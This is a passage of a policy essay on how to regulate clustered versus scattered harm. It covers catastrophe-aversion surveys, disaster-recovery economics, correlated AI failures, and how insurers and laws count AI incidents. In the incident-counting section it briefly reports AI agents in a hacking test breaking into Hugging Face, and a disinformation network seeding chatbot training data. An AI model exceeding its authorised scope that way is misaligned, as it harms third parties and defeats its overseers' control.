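Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing aversion and three as mixed. They conclude that people tend to be catastrophe accepting in many contexts, but that it is unclear whether society as a whole is catastrophe averse, or should be.

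This count overstates how many studies tested attitudes to clustering. In one experiment by Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders were at risk from a disease, and there was too little serum to protect them all fully. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving larger doses only to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. Both options had ten expected deaths.

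All but one of the 53 subjects chose equal doses. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll more variable, but the difference is tiny (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones). The subjects' choices also almost perfectly matched their judgements of which option was fairer, so they probably chose based on fairness.

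One of the three results that the review counts as aversion is also doubtful. In a 1982 study by Hammerton and colleagues, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one person to save 99 others, rather than leaving each of the 100 with an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

### Why do people make these choices?

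Rheinberger and Treich think dislike of unequal outcomes may be the most important cause, because everyone has the same outcome if an accident kills either everyone or nobody. But this can't easily explain the Underground results, in which most passengers survive either way.

Many of those respondents doubted that spending money would prevent large accidents, because they thought the causes were unique and hard to predict. Rheinberger's subjects said that planners should be accountable for repeated small accidents, but regarded rare large ones as random. These are beliefs about what safety measures can achieve, so a regulator with good evidence that a measure works has no reason to defer to them.

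The wording of a question can reverse the majority. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of deaths, 78% rejected the certain loss of 400 people and chose a gamble with a 1 in 3 chance that nobody would die and a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 would. When they described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option. Swings this large make it hard to say which answer represents people's real preference.

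People also become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that when many more people were at risk than a life-saving programme would save, the number saved hardly affected how people evaluated it. Numbing would explain a power below 1, such as Rheinberger's 0.84. If numbing is the cause, the choice is probably a mistake, because the thousandth victim loses as much as the first.

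Dread might lead people to give priority to preventing large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that it explains why people seem averse to nuclear disasters but not to road accidents, over which they have more control. However, Itaoka and colleagues found that the word "nuclear" made no significant difference to what people would pay. In Britain, people dread rail accidents considerably more than road accidents, but Jones-Lee and Spackman report that this has little effect on how much they would pay for rail safety. A possible reason is that rail accidents are much less likely.

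Not knowing the odds might also make people more averse to large accidents, because they may focus on the worst outcome. But in experiments, people often prefer unknown odds to known ones when they face losses or unlikely events. People also tend to exaggerate small probabilities, which should make them more worried about rare disasters. Most studies still found catastrophe acceptance, so Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other psychological factors outweigh this tendency.

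### AI catastrophe and everyday AI harm

Recent surveys about AI have also found more concern about everyday harm. In April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. According to Neuroscience News, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about threats to humanity's survival. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harm.

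*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The aim was to find messages that would create public demand for regulation, so the study measured how motivating each message was rather than how bad people thought the harm would be.

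Neither study shows that people accept clustered harm, because someone who thinks AI is likely to take their job but very unlikely to cause human extinction can worry more about the job, whatever they think about clustering. A direct test would ask people to choose between preventing system A's ten separate deaths a year and preventing system B's 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000. The studies do suggest that a law confined to catastrophes, such as SB 53, leaves out many of the harms that worry people most.

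### Should public preferences set the limits?

The case for following these preferences is that the public bears the risks and pays for the precautions. Jones-Lee and Spackman accept this as the basis for valuing safety but treat the resulting values as one input to a decision.

Researchers' own surveys give reason for some caution about people's answers. In a 1982 road safety study, over a third of respondents who offered any money would pay the same for two risk reductions of different sizes. In a 2007 online survey, over 20% of the people who compared two injuries rated one that would heal in 4–7 days without a hospital visit as worse than one that required a night in hospital and took 10–14 days to heal. Questions about rare disasters are harder to answer than these, and researchers can only ask about hypothetical choices.

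The findings are also hard to apply to AI because most of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's review involve fewer than 1,000 lives. A passenger who thinks 30 deaths in one crash are no worse than 30 separate deaths may think differently about an event that kills ten million people and leaves a country without a working government. Answers about train crashes therefore provide little guidance on system C.

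Regulators also can't use public opinion to justify stricter limits on large accidents if they cite it only when it favours such limits. Taken literally, Rheinberger's power of 0.84 would justify an F-N limit line with a slope of -0.84, which is more lenient towards large accidents than the British line. If both lines permitted the same frequency of accidents with at least one death, the new line would permit accidents with 1,000 or more deaths about three times as often. Few regulators would accept that because of a survey about road accidents. They would presumably point to the wider damage from a large accident, which is a better argument for a strict limit than public fear.

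## Is a society less able to recover when harm comes all at once?

A society usually recovers more slowly from one large loss than from the same total loss spread over several smaller events, because it has a limited number of builders, nurses and hospital beds at any one time. Researchers can measure the harm this delay adds, whether or not they think deaths are worse simply because they happen together. That added harm is much smaller where repairs speed up or help arrives from elsewhere.

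### A simple model of repair

Suppose a country can rebuild 1,000 homes a year and a storm destroys 10,000. Rebuilding takes ten years, and the number of missing homes falls steadily from 10,000 to zero. An average of 5,000 homes are missing over that period, so the total loss is 50,000 home-years (one home-year is one home missing for one year). Now suppose ten storms destroy 1,000 homes each, and the country finishes rebuilding after each one before the next arrives. An average of 500 homes are missing for a year after each storm, so the total loss from all ten is 5,000 home-years. The ten storms destroy as many homes as the single storm but cause a tenth of the loss.

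In general, if damage D is repaired at a fixed rate r, the work takes D/r years and the average amount missing is D/2. The loss over time is therefore

D/2 × D/r = D²/2r.

Doubling the damage quadruples the loss because of the time people spend waiting for repairs. The formula resembles the power weights that some analysts apply to death tolls, but those weights reflect a judgement about how bad large accidents are.

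Engineers draw the same quantity as a "resilience triangle", with the initial loss as its height and the recovery time as its width. Zobel (2010), in *Comparative Visualization of Predicted Disaster Resilience*, points out that a deep loss with a quick recovery can have the same area as a shallow loss with a slow one, although a manager may strongly prefer one of them. Zobel therefore estimates initial loss and recovery time separately. The area grows with the square of the damage only if recovery time grows in proportion to damage. If a country could rebuild 10,000 homes as quickly as 1,000, clustering the damage would not increase its total loss.

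The timing of small events matters as much as their size. The table shows the loss from ten storms at different intervals, assuming each storm damages 1,000 homes and the repair rate is the same 1,000 homes a year.

| Timing of the ten storms | Home-years lost |
|---|---|
| All at once | 50,000 |
| One every five weeks or so, all within a year | 45,500 |
| One every six months | 27,500 |
| One a year, or less often | 5,000 |

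Ten small storms within a year are almost as bad as one large storm, because the country has rebuilt only 900 homes by the time the last one strikes. A limit of 1,000 homes per event would allow all ten. The relevant measure is the harm in each recovery window, which is the time a society needs to repair the damage from an event. A yearly limit could also allow too much harm. If it allowed the loss of 2,000 homes a year and the country could rebuild only 1,000, the backlog would grow by 1,000 every year.

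The model suits homes, power lines and computer networks because people lose the use of them for a time and then get it back. It doesn't suit deaths, because nobody can restore the victims, but survivors can slowly replace the work the dead did. The small country that lost 300 of its 400 doctors in a plane crash would have to train new ones, and its patients would go without care in the meantime. Clustered harm can therefore cause further deaths by overloading a service that keeps people alive.

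### Faster repairs in larger events

Repair rates are rarely fixed. Carrington, Dobson and Wang (2020), in *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data*, analysed 32,291 power outages that one electricity distributor recorded over five years. They grouped the outages into 2,618 events, each lasting until everything worked again. In events with ten outages, crews took an average of 527 minutes from the first repair to the last, or about 59 minutes per repair. In events with 100 outages, they took 3,038 minutes, or about 31 minutes per repair.

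Their formula for customer-hours without power contains a term that grows roughly with the square of the number of outages, as the simple model predicts. But the formula multiplies that term by the gap between the pace of failures and the pace of repairs, and that gap was small. With their figures, it gives about 1,400 customer-hours for ten outages and 16,000 for 100. Ten times as many outages therefore led to about 12 times as many customer-hours without power, rather than 100 times. Crews worked faster in larger events and could start repairs while the storm was still causing failures.

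These results cover events with up to 250 outages. The distributor had too few larger events for reliable estimates, so the data show how well a utility copes with an ordinary storm, but not with a hurricane that destroys much of its network.

### Hurricane Katrina and larger disasters

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana in 2005. Hallegatte (2008), in *An adaptive regional input-output model*, simulated its effects with a model of how the state's industries supply one another. The direct losses, the value of what the storm destroyed, were $107 billion. Production lost during rebuilding brought the total to $149 billion.

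Hallegatte then varied the size of the disaster in the model. Direct losses below $50 billion caused almost no further loss overall, but when direct losses exceeded $200 billion, the total loss was twice the direct loss. One $200 billion disaster would therefore cost about $400 billion, while four $50 billion disasters would cost little more than $200 billion in total, provided the state recovered from each before the next.

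*The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters* (Hallegatte, 2015) gives three reasons for this pattern. First, factories and workers with spare capacity can make up for a small loss but not a large one. Second, damage spreads between businesses. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, firms attributed 39% of their losses to disrupted transport. Third, larger disasters take longer to repair. A simple rule, in which lost production is proportional to the damage multiplied by the rebuilding time, reproduces the Louisiana results if rebuilding takes one year after losses below $50 billion, five years after $100 billion and 12 years after $200 billion. This rule has the same structure as the home-years formula.

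Rebuilding can take years even when money is available. Floods in Germany in 2002 led to €10 billion of rebuilding, equal to ten days of the country's total investment, but the work took more than three years. After the Toulouse factory explosion of 2001, repairs took several years, largely because there were too few roofers and glaziers. Spare workers can make rebuilding much faster. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, many workers were available because only half of the state's construction workers had jobs. When four hurricanes hit during a housing boom in 2004, roofers' wages rose sharply.

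Hallegatte accepts that such models can't estimate the full cost of a disaster precisely, but national statistics offer a rough check. Felbermayr and Gröschl, whom Hallegatte cites, found that disasters in the top tenth by magnitude reduced GDP growth by 3% on average, and those in the top fifth by 0.8%. They could not detect an effect from smaller ones. These results are consistent with a threshold, although a small disaster can devastate a town without showing up in national GDP.

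### Repeated disasters

*Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages* (Hallegatte and Hourcade, 2006) simulates repeated disasters in an economy resembling that of the European Union in 2001. The economy can devote only a limited share of its investment to rebuilding. Hallegatte and Hourcade set this limit at 5%, or about 1% of GDP a year, because that best reproduced Turkey's recovery from the 1999 Marmara earthquake. The table shows the total production lost after a single disaster at three levels of repair capacity.

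| Direct damage (% of GDP) | Production lost if 10% of investment can go to rebuilding | If 5% can | If 1% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | 2.51 | 2.98 | 6.64 |
| 5 | 5.98 | 7.86 | 22.06 |

With the lowest capacity to recover, one disaster that destroys 5% of GDP costs 22% of a year's production, while twenty separate disasters that each destroy 0.25% would cost about 5%. With the highest capacity, the figures are 6% and 4.4%, so clustering matters far less.

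Hallegatte and Hourcade then simulated random series of floods, storms, droughts and heat waves, and raised both their frequency and their average cost by up to six times. At each level of repair capacity, losses jumped beyond a certain threshold. Past that point, the economy was still rebuilding from one disaster when the next arrived, and so remained in what they call "perpetual reconstruction". In a conventional growth model without a repair limit, losses rose smoothly to about 2% of GDP.

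The threshold seems to exist because the economy can rebuild only so much each year. The disasters initially destroy about 0.05% of GDP a year. If they become five times as frequent and five times as costly, they destroy 1.25% a year, more than the roughly 1% that the economy can rebuild. Similarly, the country that rebuilds 1,000 homes a year would fall behind if it lost 1,100 a year, even if no storm destroyed more than 50. The need to recover therefore supports a limit on total harm, set at or below what a society can repair, as well as the limits on single disasters that people usually use it to justify.

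### Hospitals and outside help

The columns of the table partly reflect how much help arrives from elsewhere. If a whole country's builders and money go to a damaged region, Hallegatte and Hourcade think rebuilding could use 5% or 10% of national investment. If the region must rebuild alone, the share is much lower. In this respect, harm concentrated in one place is easier to repair than the same harm spread across a country, as long as everywhere else still works. An event that strikes everywhere at once leaves nobody to send help. A pandemic can leave hospitals in this position, and a fault in a widely used AI model might do the same to businesses that rely on it.

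Evidence from COVID-19 suggests that overloading hospitals leads to many deaths. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) used American data to predict 12,000 excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) two weeks after intensive-care occupancy reached 75% nationwide, and 80,000 two weeks after it passed 100%. The jump is hard to interpret because a wave of infections both fills hospitals and kills people who would have died even in an empty one. The type of regression used also normally assumes that deaths rise exponentially with occupancy. French and colleagues call occupancy a marker of wider problems, not a direct cause of the deaths.

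Comparisons are more convincing when they account for how ill patients were. According to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted from hospital strain* (2024), researchers attributed about 7,375 deaths among COVID-19 patients to overcrowding. The result held when they looked only at patients who needed a ventilator on arrival, which makes it less likely that crowded hospitals had more deaths just because their patients were sicker.

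Patients with other conditions suffered too. *COVID-19 Admission Rates and Changes in Care Quality in US Hospitals* (Meille, Owens and colleagues, 2024) used 2020 data from 3,283 hospitals to compare weeks with at least 15 COVID-19 admissions per 100 beds with weeks that had fewer than one. Among patients without COVID-19, death rates for heart failure and hip fractures were at least 20% higher in the busy weeks. These patients had slightly fewer other illnesses than those admitted in quiet weeks, so their recorded health doesn't explain the difference. However, about a fifth fewer people than usual came to hospital with the conditions in the study, and those who stayed away may have had milder cases.

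The effect doesn't always appear. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, a Canadian study, notes that before the pandemic only 18 of 30 observational studies had found higher mortality when hospitals were under strain. Hospitals can often handle a moderate surge, as the electricity crews did.

Hospitals can also add beds, but care can suffer. In *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes*, a multinational study, intensive-care units expanded to 133% of their normal beds on their busiest day in the first period studied and 163% in the second. Each nurse had more patients, and pressure sores became more common as that number rose. Units with dedicated teams to help with procedures had fewer sores. Extra beds therefore help less than ordinary ones unless hospitals add staff too.

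### Accidents as signals

An accident can also do lasting damage through what it reveals. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and the small release of radiation probably caused few cancers, if any. But the cleanup cost about $1 billion, the undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985, and regulators imposed expensive new requirements on nuclear plants across the country. Any formula that raises the death toll to a power would leave out this damage, because it gives an accident with no deaths a score of zero.

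In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic used Three Mile Island to argue that people treat accidents as signals of whether worse is to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand railways and don't expect worse to follow. But a minor accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous consequences if people see it as a warning of catastrophe.

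Such a reaction can be rational. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that reactors melt down once in 20,000 years of operation, but think there is a 5% chance that the true figure is once in 500. Then a meltdown that kills nobody occurs within the first 500 reactor-years. That is about 25 times as likely under the pessimistic estimate, so the engineers should raise that estimate's probability from 5% to about 57%. Their expected frequency of future meltdowns rises eightfold.

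The industry's decline after 1979 was only partly a response to the accident. American utilities had already begun cancelling reactors as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. A strong reaction to an accident can also cause harm. Where coal plants ran in place of reactors, their pollution killed people one at a time, and those deaths drew far less publicity than the accident.

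An accident's importance as a signal depends on how much people learn from it, which has little to do with the number of victims. This is a reason to report and investigate surprising accidents of any size. SB 53's reporting rule for loss of control partly does this, but the law's threshold for catastrophic risk would miss an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island.

### Aid, reform and losses that nobody notices

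Large disasters have the advantage of attracting more attention than small losses. After Katrina, the US government partly compensated households that had no flood insurance. The Toulouse explosion changed French planning law, and the King's Cross fire, which killed 31 people, prompted London Underground's safety research. If 31 people had died in separate falls from station platforms, the response would probably not have been the same.

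Some economists have suggested that disasters can be good for growth, because people replace old buildings and machines with better ones. Albala-Bertrand studied 28 disasters in 26 countries and found that growth usually rose afterwards. Hallegatte and Dumas (2009), in *Can natural disasters have positive consequences*, tested the idea by adding new technology to the growth model with limited repair capacity. If all rebuilding used the latest technology, the gains roughly cancelled the average losses from a series of disasters. If people rebuilt what they had before, which is often quicker, the losses were slightly larger than in a model where technology improved regardless. Neither assumption raised long-run growth or removed the threshold at which repeated disasters overwhelm repairs.

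Small losses are easy to overlook, partly because of how researchers collect data. EM-DAT, a widely used disaster database, includes an event only if at least ten people die, at least 100 people are affected, or a government declares an emergency or asks for international help. A fire that leaves three families homeless would normally meet none of these conditions. Studies that use such data can't show whether thousands of these fires do more damage than one flood.

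The families may take longer to recover than a country does after a much larger loss. A household that can save $100 a month would need eight months to recover from an $800 fraud. If it lost $800 every six months, it would never catch up, and might have to sell the tools or the car that its income depends on. This is a poverty trap, in which each loss leaves the household less able to recover from the next. Hallegatte and Hourcade suggest that repeated disasters can trap whole countries in the same way.

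A city can recover from a single disaster much faster than its poorest residents. The 2005 Mumbai floods caused about $2 billion of direct losses, and most of the reconstruction took about a year. People in informal settlements bore only about $250 million of those losses, but Hallegatte reports that their average loss was about equal to their entire savings. About 40% of the households surveyed cut back on food, and hardly any had access to loans. The poorest often own so little that their losses barely show up in national statistics.

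Insurance helps because it shares each household's loss among many others. In simulations of the Mumbai flood, lost production fell from $455 million with no insurance to $265 million with all damage insured. But an insurer can pay everyone only if most of its customers don't claim at once. Insurance therefore makes scattered losses much easier to bear, but may fail in large disasters, when people most need it.

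Spreading harm out helps recovery only if each part is small compared with what its victims can repair. A million frauds of $800 may barely affect a rich country's output but can still ruin many of the victims, who must rely on their own savings unless someone compensates them.

### Losses with no recovery

In the repair model, the loss over time grows without limit as the repair rate approaches zero. Human extinction is the extreme case, because it leaves nobody to do the repairs. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

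This looks wrong if we count only deaths. With eight billion people alive today, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more. But the first war's 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived on Earth 2,500 to 3,000 years ago. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would return to eight billion in about 460 years. Parfit noted that the Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years, so civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of what is possible, and the second war would prevent all the rest.

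One reply is that people who never exist don't lose anything. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On that view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills 80 million more people, and Parfit's ranking is mistaken. But the same view seems to permit a policy that would make life miserable in 300 years. The policy would change who met whom and which children were born, so its victims would owe their existence to it. If only harm to people who would have existed anyway counts, nobody could object on their behalf.

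Others question whether the lost future would be good. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. Few philosophers accept this, but someone who rejects it can still doubt that the next million years will contain more happiness than suffering. Parfit's ranking depends on some confidence that happiness will outweigh suffering, or that achievements such as science and art have value of their own.

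People's expectations about the future also affect how bad they think extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber put Parfit's comparison to members of the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Only about a quarter of those given the plain version thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Most of those told that survivors would build a very good future thought it was worse.

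David Thorstad points out that the future may be short in any case. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more full centuries, so preventing extinction in this one gains far less than a billion years. That greatly reduces the value at stake, but it doesn't reverse Parfit's ranking for anyone who counts future people. At about 130 million births a year, four centuries would still mean about 50 billion births, hundreds of times the 80 million extra deaths.

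Parfit's argument is about losing the last survivors, so it would apply equally if humanity died out through centuries of falling births, with no single catastrophe. It also gives no special weight to most large accidents. System C's accident would kill 10 million people, about one in 800 of those alive, and humanity would almost certainly survive it. Anyone who cites extinction as a reason to ban C therefore has to explain how the accident would lead to extinction.

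## What counts as one incident when the same AI model is used everywhere?

Everyone would count system C's disaster, with its 10 million deaths, as one incident. Counting is harder when one fault kills many people separately. Suppose a developer updates a model that doctors and patients in 40 countries use through various medical apps. The new version sometimes gives the dose of one heart drug in milligrams instead of micrograms. Over three months, 200 people in different places die of overdoses. Under a limit of 50 deaths per incident, this is either one incident with four times the allowed deaths or 200 incidents that are each within the limit.

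SB 53 wouldn't cover these deaths under either count, because it excludes accidental errors of this kind. But a general limit on single incidents would have to specify which count to use.

### Five tests for joining deaths

The table assumes that the deaths are spread evenly over the 40 countries and 13 weeks.

| Deaths belong to one incident if they share | Number of incidents | Deaths in the largest |
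|---|---|---|
| A time and place | 200 | 1 |
| A cause | 1 if the cause is the faulty update, 200 if it is each wrong answer | 200 or 1 |
| An actor | 1 if the actor is the developer, 40 if a different company runs the app in each country | 200 or 5 |
| A model version | 1 if the update stays unchanged, 13 if the developer releases a new version every week | 200 or about 15 |
| A chain of events | 1 if the chain starts with the update, 2 if a later decision starts a new one | 200 or 170 |

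Grouping deaths by time and place relies on the facts that are easiest to check. It also suits a limit meant to keep a society able to recover, since five extra deaths in each country over three months wouldn't overwhelm any hospital. But this test would never count deaths from software that people use one at a time as a single incident, however many people died.

The result of the causal test depends on how someone describes the cause. The faulty update led to all 200 deaths, but each death also required a particular wrong answer, and often a doctor or nurse who didn't notice it. The cause can also be hard to trace. The Future Society, a think tank that brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025, reports in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* that contracts often stop developers and the companies that use their models from seeing each other's data. Each side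 can then plausibly blame the other, and nobody can establish whether a fault came from the original model or from a later change.

Tests based on the actor or the version can group too many harms into one incident, as well as too few. If the same model also crashed a delivery drone, both tests could count the crash and the overdoses as one incident, even though the two faults were unrelated.

In a chain of events, each step leads to the next, as when a power cut stops a water pump and the lack of water closes a hospital. One overdose doesn't lead to another, so the 200 deaths form a chain only in the sense that the update caused them all. If a hospital reports the fault after 30 deaths and the developer leaves the update in place, a court could reasonably treat that decision as a new event that caused the other 170 deaths.

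AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make actors harder to count. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Those agents could count as 700 actors or as one company. A limit on harm would more sensibly treat the break-in as one incident, because the damage to the victim doesn't depend on how many copies of a program took part.

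### Occurrences and aggregates in insurance

Insurers have argued about such questions for decades because many liability policies contain both kinds of limit. A per-occurrence limit caps what the insurer pays for one event, and an aggregate limit caps what it pays in a policy year.

Suppose the developer's policy pays up to $50 million per occurrence and $100 million in aggregate, and the developer bears the first $1 million of each occurrence. Each of the 200 fatal overdoses leads to a $2 million claim, for a total of $400 million. If the deaths count as one occurrence, the insurer pays $50 million. If they count as 200 occurrences, the insurer owes $1 million for each, but the aggregate limit reduces the total from $200 million to $100 million. If the developer instead bears the first $3 million of each occurrence, the insurer still pays $50 million for one occurrence but nothing for 200,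 because each claim is below $3 million.

A company may therefore want a broad definition under one policy and a narrow one under another. General Electric wanted a broad one when it faced hundreds of thousands of claims over asbestos in its turbines. It argued that all the claims came from one occurrence, its failure to warn people. Counting them together would have given it access to extra insurance that paid only for large losses. New York's highest court disagreed in 2007 and treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence, since people had worked at different sites at different times. By the same reasoning, the overdoses would be 200 occurrences, even though they all resulted from one developer's mistake.

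The best-known dispute of this kind concerned the World Trade Center. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance per occurrence. On September 11, 2001, two planes hijacked as part of one plan hit the towers about 16 minutes apart. If the crashes counted as two occurrences, the insurers could owe about $7 billion.

Most of the insurers had agreed to provide cover but hadn't yet issued final policies, so the courts first had to establish which wording applied to each insurer. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from "one cause or to one series of similar causes". A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the attack was a single occurrence under that wording. Other insurers had relied on a form that didn't define the word, and in 2004 a jury found that the attack was two occurrences for nine of them. The number of occurrences therefore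 depended on the wording of the contract. Silverstein could collect at most about $4.6 billion.

Contracts often avoid such disputes by fixing the count in advance. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers against large losses, use hours clauses. A typical clause counts all the damage from one windstorm within 72 consecutive hours as one incident, and clauses for floods often allow 168 hours. The insurer can usually choose when the period begins. A similar clause would divide the overdoses into about 30 incidents of six or seven deaths if it used 72-hour periods, or 13 incidents of about 15 deaths if it used 168-hour periods. With the 72-hour limit, the Hugging Face break-in might count as two incidents, since the intruder moved through the company's systems for most of four days, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

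Manufacturers' insurance policies sometimes contain a batch clause, which counts all injuries from the same defect in one batch of a product as one occurrence. If a contaminated batch of pills killed 200 people in 40 countries, those deaths would be one occurrence. The clause fits the dosing example well because every copy of a model version is the same. It would leave out the drone crash because it groups injuries by defect. But a batch contains a limited number of pills, while a model version can answer any number of questions, so a "batch" of AI answers could include every answer the version ever gives.

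### How insurers responded to AI in 2025 and 2026

An aggregate limit caps what an insurer pays for one client's claims, so it doesn't protect the insurer when one fault causes losses for many clients. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. If all the clients use one model and its errors affect them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. Each client has only one loss, so the aggregate limits in their policies don't reduce the payout.

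Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, said in November 2025 that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims at once from one AI provider's mistake (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*).

Many American insurers responded by asking regulators for permission not to cover AI. In 2026 more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained the option to exclude generative AI but had no current plans to do so. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to $25–50 million per client.

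Cyber insurers took a milder approach. Reuters reported in August 2026 that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI. This is partly because the American exclusions mainly concern general and professional liability insurance, which are different products from cyber insurance.

These decisions are weak evidence that AI failures will be correlated, because insurers had other reasons for caution. Lawsuits over generative AI were growing fast, and insurers couldn't see how their clients used it. CSIS also cites a report in which AI outright fails three of nine standard criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk, one of them because insurers lack information about clients.

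Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen published a study of shared AI failures in November 2026. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, reports that the study distinguishes two ways losses can spread. One is concentration, where many companies rely on the same provider or model. The other is correlation, where separate systems share data, design or ways of making decisions, and so fail alike even without a common provider. A test based on the developer or model version could group losses from concentration as one incident, but it would miss the link between losses from correlation.

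The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. One of its examples is the 2024 outage in which a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million computers, but AI wasn't directly involved. Insurers therefore had a plausible theory of correlated AI losses but little claims data to test it.

### Evidence that AI systems fail together

Tests of the models themselves provide better evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time.

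Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. But larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A hospital that consults a second strong model therefore gets less protection than it would from an independent check. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of the agreement, since several accurate models could give the same right answer and be marked wrong. Agreement on a multiple-choice test also doesn't show how often real products would harm people at the same time.

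An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), used 11 datasets to check whether competing commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech failed on the same cases. In general, more people received a wrong result from every available product than would have if the errors were independent. Improvements to individual products rarely reduced the share of people whom all of them failed. Someone who gets a wrong answer from one company can't always fix the problem by going to another.

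Shared models don't always produce shared failures. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems fail the same people more often when they share training data or a base model. Sharing training data consistently had this effect. The results for shared base models were mixed, and depended on how each system adapted the model. In the dosing example, an app that checks every dose against a medical database might avoid the fault, while one that passes on the model's answer would not.

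Errors can also spread through the text that models use. A network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence published disinformation for AI companies to collect as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, then found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. The audit shows that one source can affect several companies' products, although the average doesn't show whether the chatbots repeated the same claims.

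If an inaccurate web page had caused the dosing error in three companies' models, and each model's error had killed 40 people, no company would have exceeded a limit of 50 deaths. The 120 deaths would count as one incident only under a test based on their shared cause.

### How laws join related incidents

California's SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in August 2024 and which was later vetoed, covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. An April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead referred to cyberattack damage from "a single incident or multiple related incidents". News reports often described the bill as covering a single incident or a set of "closely linked incidents", but that phrase isn't in the passed bill's definition of critical harm.

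Suppose a gang uses a model for 20 attacks on power companies over a year, each causing $60 million of damage. The total of $1.2 billion is above both bills' thresholds.

| Text | Wording | Would it add up the 20 attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | "a single incident or multiple related incidents" | Yes, if they are related |
| SB 1047, as passed | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Yes, if they form a series |
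| SB 53, earlier draft | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Probably, because of the gang's plan |
| SB 53, as enacted | "a single incident" | Probably not |

None of the wordings specifies how close the link has to be. A prosecutor could call the attacks a series because the same gang carried them out, and the developer could reply that their targets and methods differed. The passed version of SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity to public safety, with no requirement about incidents. Together, the 200 overdoses might have met that definition, but the bill didn't specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties".

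The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, known as DORA, are more precise. They require a firm to combine computer failures that have the same apparent root cause and recur within six months, then check whether the combined failure counts as major. A similar rule for AI would combine all 200 overdoses into one incident.

How incidents are counted matters less under the EU AI Act, because one death is enough to qualify as a serious incident. A developer would have to report the first fatal overdose it connected to the model, without having to decide whether a second belonged to the same incident. That threshold works for a duty to report but is too low for a limit on use, since few regulators would ban a widely used model after one death.

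### A test on real incidents

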